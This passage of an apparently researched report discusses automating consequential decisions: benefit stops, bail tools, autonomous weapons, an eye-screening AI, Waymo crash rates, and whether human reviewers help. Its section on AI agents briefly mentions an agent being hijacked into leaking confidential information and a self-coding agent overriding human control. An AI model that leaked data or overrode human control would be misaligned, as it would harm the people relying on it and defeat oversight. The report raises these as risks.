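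| The system predicts a substitute for what matters | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs, not healthcare needs | Not if the test uses the same substitute |
| New cases differ from the training data | Some US areas had under a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in a bail tool's data | Yes, if tests on local cases confirm it |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Crime can be a spur-of-the-moment act | Yes, if such accuracy is possible |
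| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS has different false positive rates for different groups | Only if prediction is perfect or nearly so |
| Proper contests are expensive | Defendants can't correct the records that COMPAS uses | Partly, as fewer people would have errors to contest |
| People adapt to the system | A proposed transplant score gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Only if accuracy holds up after people adapt |

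Unequal errors are partly a mathematical problem. Suppose a system gives everyone either a high score, meaning a 60% chance of reoffending, or a low score, meaning 10%, and both figures are correct for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. For the scores to be correct, 800 people must have high scores, and 320 of them will not reoffend, which is 64% of the group's 500 non-offenders. In the second group, 200 people will reoffend and 200 must have high scores. Of those 200, 80 will not reoffend, which is 10% of the group's 800 non-offenders. Even though the scores are correct for both groups, a person who will not reoffend is over six times as likely to receive a high score in the first group as in the second.

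The paper's evidence supports asking its questions more strongly than it supports its general presumption. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight that were especially consequential, still in use and well documented. They found concrete or partial evidence of all seven problems in all eight, but for Velogica, a life insurance tool, all the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute such gaps largely to developers' secrecy. Eight chosen cases can't show how common the problems are elsewhere, but they give a developer good reason to check for each one.

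Wang and colleagues do not always want a person to decide. Their alternatives include a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard and a return to simple categories such as income and age, neither of which requires anyone to judge the individual. They object mainly to prediction, so having a caseworker follow the same predictions would not meet their objection.

The paper's definition doesn't cover the benefits agency's system, because the agency is deciding whether people are entitled to a payment now. The definition would apply if the agency stopped payments based on predictions that people would commit fraud next year. The agency would then need an especially strong justification, because it is a public body imposing a severe burden on people who can't go elsewhere.

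### Agents that write their own code

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out steps towards a goal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. The paper calls only this last level fully autonomous.

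The agency's system could sit on the second level, choosing between "stop" and "continue" while ordinary code does the rest. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses "fully autonomous" only for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. The agency's system would be far from fully autonomous in this sense, even though its decisions would be fully automated. Neither argument is therefore a general case against automated benefit decisions.

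Greater accuracy could address some of the concerns Mitchell and colleagues raise. They warn that mistakes accumulate as an agent works through a task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 98% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Greater reliability would also reduce the risk that similar people get different results for no good reason, but it wouldn't settle whether treating everyone identically is fair to people who need more help.

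Even an accurate agent would pose other risks. An outsider might hijack it and instruct it to leak confidential information, which it could do without error. An agent free to write its own code might also override human control, and its past accuracy would do little to help people stop it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer agents that leave people with some control.

They base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on a review of research, products and news reports, and don't measure how often harm occurs at each level. They also find that some benefits increase with autonomy, so rising risk alone doesn't show that nobody should build such an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports a more modest conclusion that is easier to defend. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a deployer can use a very capable model and still limit what it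 may do without permission.

### Where the law keeps a person

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an authority fully automate a formal decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion concerns what the authority does once the legal conditions are met, while a margin of judgement concerns whether they are met, as when an official assesses a candidate's suitability for a post. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* sets the same limit for broadcasting fee notices.

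Proof of accuracy does not lift this restriction, nor does it lift Canada's rule for its upper impact levels. The Canadian rule depends on how serious the effects are, while the German one depends on what kind of judgement the decision requires. A German authority might therefore automate a large demand for money but not a trivial discretionary favour. Legislators can also replace discretion with a rigid rule and then automate the rule, which leaves nobody with the power to be lenient. Section 35a does not cover German social benefits, which come under a separate provision. Automation there depends on whether there is any reason for an official to handle the individual case.

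France's Constitutional Council was more concerned with who controls the rules. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, it upheld a law that gave public bodies more scope to fully automate individual decisions. But it held that a public body may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. The body must understand the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how the system reached its result. A system that revised its rules without this control would fail the test even if every revision made it more accurate. The ruling protects public control of the rules more than mercy, because it does not require an official to consider each case.

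Australia has considered the opposite approach to Germany's. A 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) expressly allows automation where the decision involves discretion or "an evaluative judgement", according to Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised the bill for having few safeguards in a sensitive area. They wanted it to specify which kinds of decision are safe to automate.

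On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. It would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, disclosure of where agencies use automation, and a right to fast review, according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. Her consultation drew on constituents in a single electorate, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion.

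Chaney's main example is a tool that made the final decisions on older Australians' home support for most of a year. Staff could not override it even when they believed it was wrong, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. The government has since agreed to allow changes to results that are "clearly incorrect". This change helps with errors, but it may not help someone whose result follows the rules but is too harsh for her circumstances.

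A deployer could also reserve only unfavourable decisions for people. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a design for distributing humanitarian aid in which software may put households in a queue for review but is not allowed to reject anyone. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. Similarly, the benefits agency could automate its 80,000 continuations and send the 20,000 proposed stops to caseworkers. This works less well when money is scarce, because a household at the bottom of the queue may get nothing even though the software has not rejected it.

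### Decisions to kill

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without human intervention. A commander may choose the time and place, but nobody considers the particular person the weapon kills, so the decision to kill that person is fully automated.

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about reliability. A weapon might mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle, fail to recognise a surrender or behave unpredictably when an enemy interferes with its sensors. Better technology and testing could weaken these objections. Other people object to any machine decision to kill, even by a weapon that never chose the wrong target, because they believe a human must recognise the target as a person and make the decision to end that person's life.

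If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a series of attacks and an autonomous weapon would kill five, rejecting the weapon on principle means accepting five more deaths. Defenders of this position can reply that some ways of killing are wrong even if they result in fewer deaths. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft, on the ground that it treated people as objects. The ruling supports the idea that dignity limits killing, but not the further claim that a machine's decision is worse than a person's, since a person would have given the order to shoot.

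In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and for a separate ban on using autonomous weapons against people. A very reliable weapon might fall outside the first ban, but the second would still prohibit using it against people.

Huq is concerned that automation makes force easier to use and so encourages governments to use it more. He thinks they might be obliged to keep a person involved if doing so reduced the number of drone attacks without seriously harming a war effort. Greater accuracy would not remove this concern and could make it worse, because commanders may use a weapon more readily if they trust it. Critics also worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death.

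US policy on autonomous weapons mostly addresses reliability and command. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

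Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was also partly about reliability. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Amodei's argument applies only while models are too unreliable, so it is not an objection to every machine decision to kill.

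In November 2026, after years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva decided to draft international rules on autonomous weapons. The US and Russia have resisted binding rules. Strict testing requirements could satisfy people who worry that the weapons are unreliable, but those who object to a machine ever deciding to kill would still want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

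## Comparing the system's errors with those of the people it would replace

When the objection to automation is about accuracy, the deployer needs a human baseline, the measured performance of the people the system would replace. If the benefits agency's caseworkers erred in only 1% of cases, a system that erred in 2% would double the number of mistakes.

### Measuring the human baseline

Many organisations don't know how often their staff are wrong. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for an error rate because they leave out people who were wronged but didn't appeal. They also leave out errors in a person's favour, such as a payment that should have stopped, because nobody appeals against those. It is better to have experienced officials decide a random sample of cases afresh, with the full documents, plenty of time and no knowledge of what the caseworker or the system decided. The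 organisation can then compare the caseworkers' and the system's decisions with the officials' answers, using those answers as the reference standard.

The reference standard will contain mistakes too. If two panels of officials disagree on 3% of cases, the agency can't be confident that a 2% error rate measures the system's errors rather than errors in the standard.

The caseworkers' figure should come from their ordinary work. People who know that they are taking part in a test may be more careful than usual, which flatters the baseline, while a sample from a month with a severe backlog flatters the system. The deployer should also consider what else it could do with the money. If a week's training would cut the caseworkers' error rate to 2%, the system would no longer be more accurate. (How well caseworkers would do with the system's help is a separate question that needs its own test.)

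### Outcomes that nobody sees

Re-examining files works if the documents contain the right answer. It works less well for predictions, because the outcome is known only later, and often only for people who were treated in one way, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, she will find out whether he comes back to court, but if she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have.

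Using released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose the algorithm rates a jailed man as low risk because released men with similar records nearly always returned to court. The judge may have jailed him for a reason that isn't in the records, such as something he said in the courtroom. In that case, the released men are a poor guide to how he would have behaved.

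In their 2018 study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them, so the researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80.

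The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These simulations are weaker evidence than the comparison between judges because they include the release of some defendants whom judges jailed, and so depend on assumptions about what those people would have done if released. A judge may also have legitimate aims other than getting defendants back to court, and an algorithm that does better than the judge on that outcome could do worse on the others.

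The benefits agency has a similar problem. It will check continuing claimants again at their next review, but it stops collecting evidence about people once it stops paying them. Its routine records would therefore reveal many wrongful continuations but few wrongful stops, although a wrongful stop is ten times as harmful as a wrongful continuation. To find the wrongful stops, the agency would have to fully investigate a random sample of all stopped claims, including those of people who never complained.

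### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the agency tests 2,000 cases, and the system makes 40 errors while the caseworkers make 80. Their error rates are 2% and 4%, a difference of 2 percentage points. Another 2,000 cases would give a slightly different result, so the agency needs a margin of error. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

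√(0.02 × 0.98/2,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/2,000) ≈ 0.0054, or 0.54 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated difference, from about 0.9 to 3.1 points. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The system's advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it could be under 1 point.

If the system and the caseworkers decided the same 2,000 cases, the interval also depends on how far their errors overlap. If the caseworkers also got wrong all 40 cases that the system got wrong, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6 points. If they had no errors in common, it stays at about 0.9 to 3.1 points. The agency should therefore keep the results for each case as well as the totals.

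The same test is much less precise for small groups. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 cases concern claimants from a minority group, and the system gets two of them wrong. The error rate is again 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The system's error rate for this group might be far below the caseworkers' 4% average or well above it. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the agency would need about 400 cases from the group to bring the upper end of the interval just below 4%. A random sample would need 8,000 cases to include that many, so the agency could test fewer cases overall by sampling the group more heavily. It also needs the caseworkers' error rate for the group, which may not be 4%.

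If the system had made no errors in those 100 cases, its true error rate could still be above zero. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent cases. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

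p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 100 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the agency would need 3,000 cases without an error. A single error would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule is especially demanding for very rare harms. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock considered how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and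 Human Error* cites a 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles from the US road safety regulator. At that rate, the distance would be about 252 million miles.

That would show only that the cars were no worse than people. If their death rate were actually 1.09 per 100 million miles, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove a car's safety before its release.

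Their calculation also assumes that each mile is equally good evidence about the next one, although the software, roads and traffic keep changing. A contributor to the mailing list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that fails even under such favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic. The contributor thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the evidence engineers had before the car went on the road.

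### What an average error rate conceals

The system's overall error rate is 2%, but 5% of its decisions to stop a payment are wrong. Each year it wrongly stops payments to 1,000 of the 80,000 entitled claimants, so an entitled claimant has a 1.25% risk of losing the payment. All three figures are correct, and a deployer that publishes only one can choose the one that makes the system look best.

A system that makes fewer errors than the caseworkers can still do more harm if more of its errors are wrongful stops, which the agency counts as ten times as harmful as wrongful continuations. If the system's 40 test errors split evenly between the two, as its errors do over a year, they add up to 220 units of harm. If 15 of the caseworkers' 80 errors were wrongful stops and 65 were wrongful continuations, their total would be 215, slightly less than the system's despite twice as many errors. If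 half of the caseworkers' errors were wrongful stops, their total would be 440 and the system would be a much better choice.

An automated system's errors can be correlated, with one fault causing many of them. Suppose the system always misreads a type of payslip that appears in one case in 1,000. It would get about 100 decisions wrong every year, but a test of 2,000 cases would contain only two of these payslips on average and would have a 14% chance of containing none. A correlated fault can also wrong many people in the same week, and advice centres and tribunals would struggle to help them all at once.

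Correlated errors make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 2,000 cases came from 100 local offices, with 20 cases from each, and errors within an office had a correlation of 0.1. The test would then provide about as much information as 690 independent cases, and the interval for the system's advantage would widen to between 0.2 and 3.8 points.

The system's error rate can also change without any change to its software. The system might err in 11% of cases involving irregular earnings and 1% of the rest. If irregular earnings make up a tenth of the caseload, the overall error rate is 2%. If a recession raises their share to three tenths, the error rate rises to 4%, which was the caseworkers' rate before the recession. The caseworkers might also do worse with the new caseload, so the agency would have to measure both error rates again. Reporting its original results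 by type of case would have given the agency more warning of the problem.

### The first autonomous eye test

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported the decision. Some of the researchers worked for the system's developer, IDx.

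The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the system's photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded those images to provide the reference standard. For the 819 patients with complete results, the system and the reading centre compared as follows:

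| Reading centre's finding | System detected disease | System did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease or mild disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. But the interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below its target.

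A false alarm led to an appointment with a specialist, who could correct it, while a missed case might go unnoticed until the patient's next eye examination. Of the 581 patients the system cleared, 25 (4.3%) had disease. But the system missed only one of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight, and it found all 16 with the most advanced form.

The trial's human baseline was much weaker than its reference standard, because no ophthalmologist examined the same patients in the usual way. Abràmoff and colleagues instead cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The system did better than the ophthalmologists in all three, but their detection rates vary so widely that they seem to depend heavily on which doctors and patients a study includes.

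For many patients, the alternative was no examination, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. If half of them saw an ophthalmologist who detected 73% of cases, about 37% of all cases would be found. A test that detects 87% of cases would find as many if 42% of patients took it. Comparing the machine only with a specialist leaves out the benefit of testing people who would otherwise go unexamined.

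Of the 892 patients who completed the trial, 73 did not have fully analysable results, including 12.8% of the Black patients and 6.1% of the white patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of these two groups gives a gap of about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11. The system rejected the photographs of 33 of the 73 patients as too poor to use. The other 40 lacked a grade from the reading centre, so the system was not responsible for the whole gap. A deployer that reports accuracy only for usable cases should also report who was left out.

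The system missed about 13% of cases in the clinic, although an almost identical version had missed only 3% in a laboratory test. The paper attributes the difference partly to the harder reference standard and partly to photographs taken by less experienced staff. A developer who had relied on the laboratory result would have underestimated how many cases the system would miss in the clinic.

Much of the later evidence on autonomous eye tests concerns access. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which such a test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have used IDx-DR. Larger accuracy studies have examined a different product, EyeArt. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that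 EyeArt detected 95.7% of patients who needed a referral in a study of 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes.

The problem of selective labels returns in routine use. Specialists examine the patients the system flags, so clinics can count false alarms. Patients it clears usually don't get the reference examination, so missed cases may stay hidden for years. More than 1,000 clinics could therefore use the system without producing a reliable estimate of how much disease it misses.

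A new camera can also change the error rate. The developer's successor system uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the developer funded at eight primary care sites in 2023, with a published plan and FDA advice on its design. A deployer that changes its equipment should do the same, because the 2018 results don't automatically apply to different photographs.

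### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates alongside a human baseline for the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
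| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It builds the human baseline from police reports and official mileage estimates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

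An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

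Some of the study's samples are too small to show much. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo now reports nine injury crashes with cyclists over more than five times as many miles, compared with the 65 its human baseline would predict.

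### Which human drivers to compare with

The two sources disagree most about San Francisco's human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put their rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain part of the gap. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the IIHS figures by 0.68 makes the two baselines easier to compare:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo's baseline |
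|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The adjusted IIHS figures almost match Waymo's baselines in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's San Francisco baseline is still 3.6 times as high. Geography is a likely reason, because the IIHS study covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where it operates. This weighting is sensible in principle, since people crash more often in dense traffic, but it makes the result depend on Waymo's model of local risk. In San Francisco, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than its own baseline and 64% fewer than the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo's cars do better either way, but in a closer comparison the choice of baseline could decide the result, so the deployer shouldn't make that choice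 alone.

Both baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes them appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary driving, but less useful for judging whether the cars drive as well as a careful person would. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a stricter standard that Waymo also uses, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo can compare its cars with this driver in simulations, but not in crash statistics, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and fully attentive.

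*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, so better cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

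Empty cars explain some of the difference in injury rates. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, but about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's driverless crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from every company that reports to the federal regulator. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when only cars with passengers were counted, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Having no one in the car also prevents real injuries, although this benefit would shrink if empty cars added enough traffic.

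Waymo's results don't show that other companies' cars are safe. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and it does so voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo's results also may not carry over to new places, since its current cities have little snow and the comparison leaves out freeways. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) points out that crash rates also omit other ways a ride can go badly wrong.

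Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

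Waymo has since driven much further, but says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and it groups them with serious-injury crashes. Its total mileage also combines several versions of the software, and miles driven with earlier versions are weak evidence that a new one is safe.

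## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the results

Even if the benefits agency's system makes half as many errors as its caseworkers, the agency could have caseworkers check the system's decisions before they take effect. The caseworkers would correct some errors but create others by reversing correct decisions. Because 98% of the system's decisions are correct, reviewers have far more opportunities to introduce an error than to fix one.

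Whether review helps depends largely on the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct (the catch rate) and the share of its correct decisions that they change (the wrongful reversal rate).

### When review does more harm than good

Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 40% of errors and reverse only 1% of correct decisions. If they review all 100,000 decisions, they correct 800 of the system's 2,000 errors. But they also reverse 980 of its 98,000 correct decisions, so total errors rise to 2,180.

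A human reviewer's effect on harm depends on which decisions they review. If a wrongful continuation counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful stop as 10, the system causes 11,000 units a year without review.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 stops | 400 wrongful stops (4,000 units) | 190 wrongful continuations (190 units) | 3,810 units less |
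| 80,000 continuations | 400 wrongful continuations (400 units) | 790 wrongful stops (7,900 units) | 7,500 units more |
| All 100,000 | 800 (4,400 units) | 980 (8,090 units) | 3,690 units more |

When a reviewer wrongly reverses a decision to continue, the result is a wrongful stop, which is the more harmful kind of error. Having reviewers check only the decisions to stop therefore reduces total harm by about a third, whereas having the same reviewers check every decision would increase it by about a third.

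The answer also changes with the catch rate. If the wrongful reversal rate stays at 1%, the results are:

| Catch rate | Reviewing only stops | Reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 units more harm | 7,980 units more harm |
| 20% | 1,810 less | 5,890 more |
| 40% | 3,810 less | 3,690 more |
| 60% | 5,810 less | 1,490 more |
| 80% | 7,810 less | 710 less |
| 100% | 9,810 less | 2,910 less |

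Reviewing only the stops reduces harm if reviewers catch more than 1.9% of the wrongful ones, while reviewing both stops and continuations reduces harm only if they catch more than about 74% of all errors. Even if reviewers caught every error, reviewing only the stops would reduce harm more.

A short formula gives the break-even point for any group of decisions. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the wrongful reversal rate. Let F be the harm that a reviewer removes by fixing an error, and N the harm that she causes by creating one. Review reduces harm when:

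c × e × F > r × (1 − e) × N

Dividing both sides by r × e × F gives:

c/r > (1 − e)/e × N/F

The right-hand side is 19 × 1/10, or 1.9, for the agency's stops and 79 × 10, or 790, for its continuations. The reviewers' catch rate is 40 times their wrongful reversal rate, which is more than enough for stops but far too low for continuations.

Review also becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If better software cut the share of stops that are wrong from 5% to below about 0.25%, the same reviewers would do more harm than good even when they checked only stops.

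The formula leaves out the time that review takes. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, checking 20,000 stops takes 5,000 hours, or 12.5 hours for each wrongful stop corrected. An agency might well consider that worthwhile, but it should compare it with what else its staff could do in those hours.

### Accepting too much and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers the catch rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it can lead to: errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker would make an error of commission if she approved a stop when a payslip in the file showed that the claimant was entitled to the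 money. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight.

In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even for very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Since the researchers made up the suggestions, the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

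People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion or automation neglect. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, said at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that the radiologists gave the output too little weight. A reviewer who distrusts the AI in this way may catch many errors but also reverse many correct decisions.

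Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may just replace one error, accepting the AI's wrong decisions, with another, rejecting its correct ones. A deployer has to measure the rates of both errors to find out whether the instruction has improved review.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

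The differences below are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as a benefits decision does, the second g was −0.27.

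The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one study that used the same experimental design for different tasks, the results were:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
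| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who barely beat a coin toss at spotting fake reviews, for example, have little basis for deciding which of the AI's judgements to reject. If this is right, the benefits agency's caseworkers may not be good at knowing when to override its system, since the agency wants to automate because the system is better than they are.

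These experiments mostly tested AI from before capable language models were common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. As of 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

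The second figure looks worse than the 2024 one, but their intervals overlap, so the difference isn't good evidence that combinations have deteriorated. The second figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed mistakes. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction, and it would be unwise to assume that newer AI has made human review more useful.

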